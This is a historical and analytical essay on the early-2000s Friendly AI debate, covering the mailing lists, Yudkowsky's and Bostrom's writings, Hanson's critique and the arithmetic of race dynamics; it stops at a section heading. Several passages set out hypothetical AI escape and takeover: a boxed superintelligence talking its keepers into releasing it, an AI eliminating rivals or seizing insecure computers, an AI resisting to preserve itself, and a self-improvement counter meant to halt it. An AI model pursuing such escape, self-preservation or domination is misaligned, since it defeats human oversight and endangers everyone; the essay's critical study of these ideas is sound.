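# Friendly AI, the paperclip maximiser and the race to build the first superintelligence: an early-2000s debate and its later influence

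## Who was debating superintelligence in the early 2000s, and in what terms?

Friendly AI is the name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, gave around 2000 to an artificial intelligence that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. The best-known example of the opposite is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine far cleverer than any human whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both ideas belong to a debate that took place on a handful of email lists in the early 2000s. Yudkowsky and his allies held that the first machine much smarter than humans would determine everyone's future, so a project that worked to make its AI friendly had to finish before one that did not. They feared that a careless project would, by mistake, build a machine that filled the world with paperclips or pursued some other goal with the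 same indifference to human life.

### The lists and the people on them

The debate took place within transhumanism, a movement whose members hope to use technology to escape the biological limits on human lifespan and intelligence. In the 1990s one energetic branch called itself Extropian, after "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. A writer for The Observer (1995) met some Extropians in a crowded apartment in Culver City, California, and described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians with no patience for gloomy talk about finite resources. The main force behind them was Max More, a thirty-year-old from Bristol. *The Subculture* reports that the movement had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around 1990. A founder of the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the movement, later recalled in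 a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that two graduate students had started the institute "with no money".

The Institute did have an email list. In the early years only paying members could read it, and they could not share its messages. After hearing that nobody had archived those years, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: Nextropians* that the loss was like the burning of the library of Alexandria. In a reply under the same heading, More told him to relax and said he had kept practically everything since the list began in 1991 or 1992.

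*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the announcement of a browsable copy of the old archive, gives about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. Traffic was sometimes much lower. Wilson (1994) forwarded the list's own statistics, which show 24 messages from 23 May to 3 June of that year. Contributors included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. The list also covered Mars, cryonics and politics, among other subjects, so the number who argued seriously about superintelligence must have been well below 2,000.

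In April 1999, when he was nineteen, Yudkowsky announced a mailing list for "Singularitarians". In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he praised the Extropians for their brilliance but reported repeated complaints about them, including that they spent too little time on what to do now. He vetted subscribers himself, asking people he did not know to send a sample post, some information about themselves, or "a reason why I should be begging you to join".

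SL4, the list that lasted, opened on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky used for how startling a person would find an idea about future technology. An early participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky complained that most people stop thinking coherently when a technology is too many levels above what they know. SL4 was for the most shocking material, and he moderated it accordingly. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list.

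SL4 remained closely connected to the Extropy Institute. Its first chat session used the Institute's server. In late 2004 the two still shared a machine, and SL4's chat page mentioned "considerable overlap" among the people in their chat rooms. Agreement between mailing lists in this period is therefore weak evidence, since it often came from the same people.

### An institute on a subsistence salary

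On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. Its stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". (In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, the name under which most people now know it.)

The Institute had very little money or staff for that purpose. In *The SIAI Voice*, the first bulletin by its new executive director, Emerson (2004) thanked nine donors for March and April. Edwin Evans had given $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200, two others had given $200 each, and five people were paying between $10 and $150 a month. Emerson was also looking for someone to match donations of up to $10,000, all of it to go towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The Institute was raising money to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence,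 meaning a machine with a human-like range of abilities rather than skill at one task, and the development team had two confirmed members.

Nick Bostrom connected this community to academia. He had been a member of the Extropians list, and in 2004 he chaired the World Transhumanist Association, whose annual conference the Singularity Institute sponsored. He was also a professional philosopher with a doctorate from the London School of Economics and a research post at Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. He could turn an idea from the lists into a journal article, with definitions and references, where it could reach readers who would never have joined SL4.

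Journalists mainly saw the subject as a curiosity. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), published by Wired on 19 April, introduced Yudkowsky as a 21-year-old who had devoted his life to an "undeniably unusual pursuit", planning for the day when computers become far smarter than people. He had spent eight months on an essay about it and released a draft the day before. The headline referred to HAL, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001*, although the essay was meant to break that kind of association.

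Yudkowsky's ideas were controversial even among transhumanists, who were comfortable with life extension and mind uploading. On the Extropians list, Eugene Leitl accepted that Yudkowsky was a real person but not that he had a real project. He sided with an anonymous critic who wrote, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Tymes (2001) agreed with Leitl in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, despite having once offered to help implement part of Yudkowsky's plan.

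### The working vocabulary

"Singularity" was the word everyone used, and they did not all mean the same thing by it. Robert Munafo keeps a personal page on the movement, and according to Munafo (2025), in *Extropianism*, Extropians in the late 1990s expected the Singularity around 2027, a date they got by averaging several extrapolations. One of these fitted world population to the formula

population = C / (K − year)

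with C at about 200 billion and K at 2027. For 1998 the formula gives 6.9 billion, roughly a billion too many. As the year approaches 2027 the bottom of the fraction shrinks to nothing and the population becomes infinite. Nobody believed that it would. They took the breakdown of the formula, and of others like it, as a sign that some transformation was due, past which useful prediction would stop.

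By 2004 the Institute had given "singularity" a narrower, more definite meaning. Emerson's bulletin defines it as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", whether by AI, brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering or scanning a brain and running it as software. This definition includes neither a curve of technological progress nor a date. It also makes the singularity something people bring about, rather than a trend that arrives whoever is in charge. The builder of a smarter-than-human mind can build it well or badly, and early or late.

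The Institute chose to pursue AI because it judged AI to be the route a small organisation could most easily speed up. In particular, it favoured a "seed AI", a program designed to improve its own design and so grow from modest beginnings. Such a program might become a superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. List members also called such a being a "Power". Bostrom also supplied the term "singleton" for a single decision-maker at the top level of the world with no effective rival, which could be a world government or a machine.

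### From trusting intelligence to designing for Friendliness

Yudkowsky was not worried about any of this at first. In March 1999 the Extropians were discussing whom one could trust with the first steps beyond human intelligence. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, answered that neither he nor his correspondent would do anything irrevocable without first having enough superintelligence to reach "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". If that is right, and if that truth includes what is worth doing, then the builder's values hardly matter, because a sufficiently intelligent mind will correct them, and the remaining task is to create that intelligence. He acknowledged that other people had to ask whether a Power might stay sensitive to its initial conditions.

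In March 2000, a list member who signed himself den Otter argued with Yudkowsky about the dangers of superintelligence. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky: Both!*, den Otter (2000) wanted concerned individuals to warn the leading AI scientists and their funders that their work could wipe out the human species. Xiaoguang Li summarised den Otter's fear in a passage quoted in a reply of 17 March 2000. On this account, a Power (a superintelligence) would at best be neutral towards humans, and its actions might as well be random from our point of view. At worst, it might exterminate people to ensure its own continuance, if that is a goal of everything that exists.

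In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied that the reasoning den Otter imagined was too stupid for a mind far beyond the human level. Even simple planning programs, he wrote, can avoid adopting a subgoal that interferes with the goal it is supposed to serve, so such a mind would hardly make that mistake. This is sound as a point about planning, but it protects people only if the top-level goal is a good one. A machine that pursued a worthless goal with perfect consistency would not be making the error he described, and den Otter's worry would remain. The paperclip maximiser later became the standard way of making this point.

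Recollections of the period tend to simplify this. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes SL4 debating whether advanced AI was safe or dangerous by default, with Yudkowsky arguing that it was dangerous. He did come to hold that position, but in the month after the list opened he was still arguing against fears like den Otter's.

By that autumn Yudkowsky was writing up his thoughts on what he now called Friendly AI, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) appeared on 15 June 2001. It runs to nearly 300 pages, including a glossary of about 45 pages. It defines Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that have advanced at least far enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and "perhaps far beyond". The definition specifies how a system should act but not how to achieve this, so Friendliness need not mean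 copying the human instinct for friendship into software.

Because the definition still applies as the AI becomes more intelligent, it excludes any safeguard that works only while the AI is less intelligent than its keepers or believes something false. Such a safeguard will fail once the AI improves. He also thought designers should not assume that they could restrain the machine by force.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the definition settled little. He wrote that twenty futurists asked which actions are Friendly would give twenty different answers. His own short version was the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he offered as a summary for human readers, not as an instruction a young AI could follow. He also considered a sceptic's objection that an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might convert the whole solar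 system into computing hardware and exterminate humanity in the process. He replied that everyone who hears this story, including the sceptic, recognises the outcome as unfriendly. He argued that people have some inner complexity that lets them judge such cases, and that an AI that fully understood it might not need a perfect one-paragraph definition. Somebody would still have to build an AI that both understands human judgement and acts on it.

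Yudkowsky called the agents in *The Matrix* and Skynet, the military computer in *Terminator 2*, "obviously unFriendly", but he did not want readers to reason from them. Before his main argument he placed a short meditation on the stories people tell about AIs, as enemies to enslave, allies who may turn traitor or comrades whose affection may not last. He traced all of these stories to evolved human social instincts. One of his section headings reads "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", and another dismisses the idea of AIs in political revolt as absurd. Since a machine does not share human ancestry, an unFriendly AI need not hate anybody or resent its makers. In his abstract Yudkowsky listed "uncaring" alongside "malevolent" and "hostile", to include the indifferent AI that the films had left out.

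It is harder to say how strongly Yudkowsky believed in that possibility in 2001. He wrote then that the future of humanity was at stake. But in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) remembered having treated Friendliness as something to do "just to be sure", on the reasoning that a design certain to be Friendly was a better choice than one that only might be. He recalled being unsure whether a superintelligence devoted to paperclips was even possible, and by his account his doubts lasted into 2002. The two attitudes are compatible, since people can take precautions against a disaster they don't expect. His recollection should still be treated with some caution, because he admitted to being unsure of the order of events and was using his younger self as a cautionary example. One reader who had followed the work at the time also placed most of the change about a year earlier.

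### A race condition

The argument that grew out of all this describes something like what programmers call a race condition, a situation in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Suppose two cash machines serve one account holding £100, and each receives a request for £80. If one finishes before the other starts, the second does not pay out. If both read the balance before either has updated it, both pay out, and the bank loses money even though each machine followed its instructions. The AI projects in the argument are in a similar position because they run at the same time, nobody coordinates them, and they all affect the same future.

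In September 2000, during a quarrel over whether anyone should use threats to stop AI developers, Yudkowsky admitted in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that he was not keen on trusting the competence of whoever built the first AI. But he thought coercion would only make matters worse. This left him to write up what he knew about Friendly AI and "try to *be* the first".

Being first is decisive only if the winner pulls away from everyone else, and people disagreed from the beginning about whether that would happen. Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of an AI company called Webmind, read Yudkowsky's early drafts and traded comments with him on SL4. In October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* that Goertzel was picturing a Friendly AI whose intelligence would rise slowly, inside an economy still run by humans. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was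 more likely, or at least that it made sense to design for one.

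## Why did they think the first superintelligence would settle the future?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought that an AI able to do AI research would improve itself faster and faster, invent technologies that nobody else had, and use them to stop anyone from building a competitor. What happened to everyone would then depend on the goal it started with. Goertzel imagined AI becoming more capable slowly, in an economy that people still ran. In that case, the first project to succeed would gain a much smaller advantage, like the one a company gets from a better product.

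### How one machine could leave the rest behind

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky later tried to meet that condition by designing a machine that would want to be Friendly.

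Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, thought Good had understood the runaway growth in machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the change to the appearance of the human mind. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such trials much faster still would be another jump of the same kind, and it could use its speed to create even more intelligent machines.

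By 1998 Yudkowsky had put figures on this loop in an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose that computers as intelligent as people take over the job of making computers faster, and that their first doubling in speed takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

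and at the end of it the speed is infinite. The economist Robin Hanson quoted the passage that September in a debate about Vinge's idea, and his post survives in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to illustrate positive feedback, and that the scenario was not a plausible one. He nevertheless called it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought as opposed to its speed.

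Yudkowsky thought that a seed AI that is not very intelligent could make a few improvements to its own code and then get stuck. He proposed that there was a "Transcend Point", a level beyond which each gain in intelligence makes the AI efficient enough to achieve another. Its programmers have to do the work of improving it only until it reaches that point.

All three men thought the final transition could be quick. Vinge imagined researchers adjusting a few parameters and predicted that "a month or two (or a day or two) after that" people would be living in the post-human era. Yudkowsky estimated in 1998 that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after somebody built an AI with superhuman scientific abilities. Bostrom argued in his 2003 philosophy paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that reaching human-level AI looked much harder than going from there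 to superintelligence, so the final transition might be "a matter of days rather than years". He added that software costs almost nothing to copy, so once one artificial mind exists, there can be as many as the available computers will hold.

None of them derived these figures from a model of how AI research works. Vinge admitted he had only analogies. The upper end of Yudkowsky's range is nearly nine thousand times the lower end, which reflects how little he knew.

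The argument also depended on technology, because fast thought alone does not move anything in the physical world. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop almost any technology that people could already foresee. His main example was mature molecular manufacturing, the construction of objects with precise control over their molecules, which Eric Drexler had made famous in the 1980s. Bostrom thought this would bring very powerful computers, self-reproducing space probes and weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power".

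In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described how an AI without a factory could start developing nanotechnology. It would work out how proteins fold so that it could design proteins that act as tiny machines. It would then order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn the DNA into protein. He thought the AI might therefore have nanotechnology as soon as the two laboratories filled its orders.

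That is the weakest part of the case. A superintelligence could speed up the design work, but it would still have to test the molecules, and the experiments could go no faster than the chemical reactions allowed. In the 1998 debate Yudkowsky said that he had an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and that Drexler had assured him of the existence of fast infrastructure. If Drexler doubted that anyone could program such fast computers, Yudkowsky would reassure him in turn. The forecast therefore relied on Drexler's optimism about nanotechnology and Yudkowsky's optimism about AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued, as a fallback, that a superhuman mind would have enormous power even without any such technology.

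With that power, Bostrom thought, the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" have no rival. It could kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their interference. Locking it in an isolated computer with only a text screen might not help, because it could talk its keepers into releasing it. Vinge had made a similar point by asking readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers thought a million times more slowly. A prisoner would have a year to think for every half-minute that passed outside, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually escape by offering "helpful advice".

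A hostile machine would have obvious reasons to remove its competitors. Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly one might also prevent anyone else from building an uncontrolled superintelligence. He imagined each new AI founding its own community with its own defences. Most of these AIs would be good, but as more arrived, one would eventually be an aggressor that overran everyone not protected by an existing superintelligence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. Even if every community's defences held, somebody could torture the people inside one and no outsider could stop it. Yudkowsky therefore thought that a Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", named after the system operator of a computer network, and act as a single operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It would leave people alone until someone tried to harm someone else. He insisted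 that this was a prediction, not part of the design. If the AI concluded that several independent civilisations would be better for people, it should create those instead.

Bostrom also expected a superintelligence with a definite top goal to keep that goal, because changing it would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. The designers' choice of goal would then be permanent as well as decisive. He wrote that "our entire future may hinge on how we solve these problems."

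### What a six-month lead is worth

How much being first matters depends mostly on speed, as a toy calculation makes clear. Two AI projects grow at the same steady rate, and one of them is six months ahead. The leader's advantage is the number of times its capability doubles in six months:

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's advantage |
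|---|---|---|
| two years | ¼ | 1.2 times |
| year | ½ | 1.4 times |
| month | 6 | 64 times |
| week | 26 | 67 million times |

If both projects double in capability every year, a six-month lead puts the leader about 40 per cent ahead. This is a useful advantage, but several competitors working together could easily outweigh it. If they double every week, the same lead makes the leader about 67 million times (2 to the power 26) as capable, and no alliance of followers could make up the difference. The race argument therefore depends on the speed of takeoff.

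"Capability" here is a number that doubles, and nobody knows what it would mean for one mind to be 67 million times as capable as another. In this calculation, the follower stays six months behind however fast both projects grow, and in six months it will have everything the leader has today. If the leader does nothing with its advantage, or if both projects reach some ceiling on intelligence, the follower catches up. A fast takeoff gives the leader a period in which it can do things that nobody else can. To settle the future, it has to use that period to stop the others, so Bostrom's claims about new technology and blocking rivals matter as much as his claim about speed.

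If growth speeds up as capability rises, the gap is even wider. In the four-year scenario from *Staring into the Singularity*, a follower that starts six months late has doubled its speed only three times, to eight times its starting speed, when the leader's speed becomes infinite.

### What Friendly AI was racing against

Yudkowsky worried about more than a careless rival. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* opens by comparing progress in Friendly AI with progress in other technologies, computing power, unFriendly AI and public awareness. For each, he asked whether the passage of time favoured the people trying to build a safe machine, and he mostly concluded that it did not.

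Yudkowsky began with a warning about how people think about risks to the whole species. Bostrom had called such dangers "existential risks", and had ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in a list of eleven ways humanity might suddenly end. Yudkowsky feared that people who found every such risk unacceptable would choose badly among them. Instead of accepting a 20 per cent risk, they might choose a plan with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk, because it offered some hope of complete safety. The overall risk under that plan is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent. He believed that some dangerous technology was coming in any case, so he wanted to know which one people should face first.

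He chose AI because it could have a conscience. A Friendly AI working in nanotechnology could help build defences and refuse to develop weapons. He also looked forward to the day when an AI at DoubleClick, an internet advertising company, would refuse to target cigarette advertisements. He had argued elsewhere that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but here he called this "logically beside the point". He argued instead that safe AI would do more to reduce the danger from nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would do to reduce the danger from AI.

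Computing power was a different kind of competition, because it kept growing whatever anybody decided. In March 2001 a single chip could do about a billion operations a second, and the figure doubled every couple of years. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to create an AI as a line far above the human level and slowly coming down. Beneath it stood a row of peaks, one for each AI project, with heights that represented the researchers' abilities. AI would arrive when the line touched the highest peak. More computing power lowers the line because it lets researchers succeed with a cruder understanding of intelligence.

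Yudkowsky expected faster chips to make it easier to build an AI, but he saw no reason why they would help make it Friendly, which he considered a problem of architecture and understanding. While hardware was scarce, he reasoned, only a very able researcher could build an AI, and that person would probably be able to understand Friendliness too. He remarked that anyone who could build an AI on a Pentium III, an ordinary home processor of the time, was vastly smarter than he was and hopefully knew far more about Friendly AI. Later, with faster hardware, any good programmer might be able to build one. He thought somebody might create an AI by accident with a computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a network a million times as powerful.

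This part of the argument assumes only that hardware can substitute for insight in building intelligence but not in making it safe, so it applies even without a hard takeoff or a rival. Yudkowsky made that claim with some caution, answering "not obviously so" when he asked whether more computing power made Friendliness easier. He had no evidence for it beyond his own theory of what Friendliness consisted of.

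The comparison with unFriendly AI was the most hopeful of the four. Yudkowsky expected the Friendly parts of an AI to take less than a tenth of the programmers' hours, because creating a general intelligence involved so much other work. He thought a careless project would therefore save little time by leaving them out, and that luck, money and talent would matter more to who finished first.

He made one exception. With enough computing power, researchers might breed their AI instead of designing it, by generating huge numbers of variations and keeping the ones that performed best. He called this directed evolution and thought it would make Friendliness harder to achieve. The evolution itself would run fast, so Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' time, and a project that "cheated" by skipping that work would finish ahead of the others. He wrote that humanity might survive with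 ten leading projects but not with a hundred. Training a neural network, in which an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system performs well, is closer to this exception than to the hand-built architecture he expected, though it is not the same as evolution.

The race also limited how careful the winner could be. *Creating Friendly AI* recommends that every self-improving program have a counter that records how many changes it has made to itself. If a normal day brings 1,000 improvements, the program should stop improving and call its programmers after 50,000 unreviewed improvements. If it reaches 51,000, it should save its state and shut down. It should check the counter after every improvement rather than every hour, because "a lot can happen in an hour". The aim was a "controlled ascent", a pause at the start of a hard takeoff in which the programmers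 could finish their work on Friendliness. But in comparing Friendly and unFriendly AI, Yudkowsky said that the pause had to be short relative to the project's lead. A team two weeks ahead could not spend months on checks, as a team two years ahead could, even if its machine needed them just as much.

He was gloomier about public awareness. He thought public approval of AI would speed it up relative to other technologies and might bring donations to non-profit projects, which would help if those projects cared more about Friendliness than companies did. Disapproval would slow AI research but hardly affect the growth of computing power, and people who feared AI in general would be unlikely to listen to anyone proposing to build a Friendly one. If governments banned the research, he expected the leading project to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state. He also thought misinformation might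 well be at its worst when it could do the most harm.

He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive "shortly after the first point where AI becomes computationally feasible", because it couldn't arrive earlier and a delay would put more hardware in the hands of more people with less understanding. This conclusion suited him, since he was trying to build Friendly AI himself. That is a reason to check the steps of his argument carefully, but not to reject them.

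### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Two years later Bostrom gave a shorter version of the argument about the order in which technologies should arrive. He assumed that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk. Advanced nanotechnology is a second risk, because people might use it for war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, but if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect people from nanotechnology. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to implement superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

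Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and superintelligence a 30 per cent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, it is 70 per cent. Developing superintelligence first is better whatever the two numbers are, provided that its risk is the same in either order.

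The risk from superintelligence may not stay the same, because getting there first means hurrying. In this example, if hurrying raises that risk from 30 to 44 per cent, the whole benefit is gone. Bostrom's "with great care" can therefore conflict with his "as soon as possible", and his paper offers no way of deciding how much care to give up for speed. The answer depends on how dangerous nanotechnology is and how soon it will come. Transhumanists around 2000 took very seriously the idea that it was both dangerous and near, and someone who does not share that view has much less reason to hurry.

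Bostrom described a race against a technology, which any careful project could win on everyone's behalf. He also worried that the people who built a superintelligence might make it serve only themselves, or might mean well but make a big mistake in designing its goals. He gave the example of a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

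### Would one project keep its lead?

Hanson, who then held a health policy post at Berkeley, was the most persistent critic of the idea that a single project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. He was not sceptical of rapid change itself. His June 1998 paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, suggested that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly a century and a half. A new technology could bring the change sooner only if it greatly raised the return on investment.

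That year Hanson also set out to get Vinge's idea a proper hearing. He invited 34 people to comment, 13 of whom did, and then opened the debate to the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He found it hard to keep the participants on one subject. By the end he had decided that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

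In the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, Hanson compared the forecasts of explosive growth with the past. Economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and had hardly changed over the twentieth century while computers became vastly faster. He also doubted the assumption in *Staring into the Singularity* that hardware would double in half the time if researchers thought twice as fast. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in power, and he did not believe that doubling the number of computer researchers the following year would halve that time. He calculated that even if computers came to make up most of the world's thinking power, the total might double only every two years. In the toy calculation above, a six-month lead would then be worth a factor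 of 1.2.

He also had an argument about a self-improving AI considered by itself. Imagine that it has a list of ideas for improving its own code, and that each idea either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. With every success it gets faster at trying the next idea. But a sensible AI will have tried the easiest and most promising ideas first, so the ones that remain are harder. Which effect wins depends on how quickly the difficulty rises. If each successful idea takes 5 per cent more work than the last, an AI that has just become 10 per cent faster will finish it sooner than the one before, and progress accelerates. If each takes 20 per cent more work, every improvement takes about 9 per cent longer than the previous one, and the AI slows down even as it becomes more intelligent. (The 5 and 20 per cent are illustrative figures and not Hanson's.)

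Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's delighted response, "Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!", and pointed out that he had already made the argument in his first comment on Vinge. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had the wrong timescale in mind. Human programmers would create a series of AIs, and Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, thought that each would either reach its full potential within a few hours or get stuck in a run that would take centuries. Observers would see ordinary progress from one model to the next until a design reached its full potential. This would make it hard to judge a rival's lead from outside.

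Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI progress would come from a few big insights, as Yudkowsky expected. Hanson replied in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that half a dozen insights would fit on a single page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that was plainly false, he argued, progress had to consist of many small insights that take years to accumulate. He added that Yudkowsky had drawn the wrong lesson from EURISKO, an AI program Yudkowsky cited as a big win. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now needed to collect enormous numbers of small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied with a news release about a biologist who had challenged the view that evolution works through many tiny mutations.

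When Hanson asked what supported the forecast of very fast growth, if not comparison with other cases, Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the AI himself and was explaining how he thought it would work. Nobody had built it, so other people had nothing to test. A few days later Yudkowsky wrote that unless the participants argued about the behaviour of a specific AI, they were "battling analogies", and no one could ever settle that. He took this as a reason to discuss his design, though it was an equally good reason to be less confident about the result.

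Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject ten years later on a blog, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. ("Foom" is their word for the sound of an AI taking off.) Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to build better tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

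Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team did this, and in 1968 it astonished an audience of a thousand computer professionals with the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson thought that if a head start with self-improving tools could let a small group overtake the world, it should have happened there. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart had lacked the "thousands of small insights" that useful tools also need, rather than some crucial idea. Those insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

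Hanson then listed the conditions that widen or narrow the best competitor's lead. The lead grows when past wins make further wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when competitors buy from one another, share standards and find out what the others are doing. He accepted that some victories had been huge, such as that of the form of life now on Earth, which seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. The inventors of farming and industry gained much less over their neighbours, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily.

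Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. The most important was "recursivity", the speed with which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools made his engineers more productive but didn't improve their brains, whereas an AI that improves its own code also improves its ability to make further improvements. He also doubted that AI projects would leak as much as Hanson expected. Engelbart was happy to share the mouse with other scientists, but teams that want different futures and believe the first to finish will get its way have a strong reason to keep secrets. An AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could also keep other AIs out of them.

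Hanson replied that he could not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. By then the disagreement was as much about sharing as about speed. The toy calculation assumes that each project grows by itself. If rivals could instead copy each of the leader's advances after two weeks, a six-month head start would be worth only two weeks, and with weekly doubling the leader's advantage would fall from a factor of 67 million to a factor of 4. Leaks can therefore undo most of the effect of a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky predicted secrecy, which would restore that effect. If people keep secrets because they believe they are in a race, they help to create one.

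In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the disagreement in terms that both sides could accept. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the example to show how much can depend on the return that an AI gets from reinvesting its intelligence in itself, and said he was not claiming that AI would behave like uranium.

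He described three cases. In a "fizzle", each gain is harder than the last, so the return is well below 1 and self-improvement soon stops. In an "explosion", the return is far above 1, and a single AI quickly gets far ahead by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers. "Combustion" is the case in between, a view he attributed to Hanson while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. Here the return is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, and any single AI contributes little compared with billions of people doing their own research. Hanson still predicts very fast growth in this case, with the economy doubling every month to every year. According to the table above, a project six months ahead at those speeds would have an advantage of between 1.4 and 64 times if it could keep its discoveries private. Hanson is confident that no one would take over the world because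 he believes a project could not keep them private.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a later interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson still held that intelligence would progress through lots of little things, as living organisms and industry do. He said he would like to see evidence such as examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that had made a large difference to performance.

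Evidence that AI helps to improve AI would not settle the matter, because similar feedback loops already existed. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and probably could not have designed it otherwise. This had gone on for years and had produced steady doubling. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?" he asked. "I don't see why." Yudkowsky's view would gain support if the doubling time shortened as machines took over more of the research, and if this happened in one project whose rivals could not keep up. If the doubling time shortened for all the projects together, he would be right about the speed, but Hanson would be right about who benefits.

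## Was racing to build a Friendly AI the right response?

A person can accept that the first superintelligence will determine the future and still think it foolish to hurry towards one. Between 2000 and 2003, critics proposed refusing to build such a dangerous machine, delaying it, or insisting on rules for building it. Yudkowsky thought none of these would work, and that trying them would leave the work to people who cared less about safety.

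### Giving the technology up

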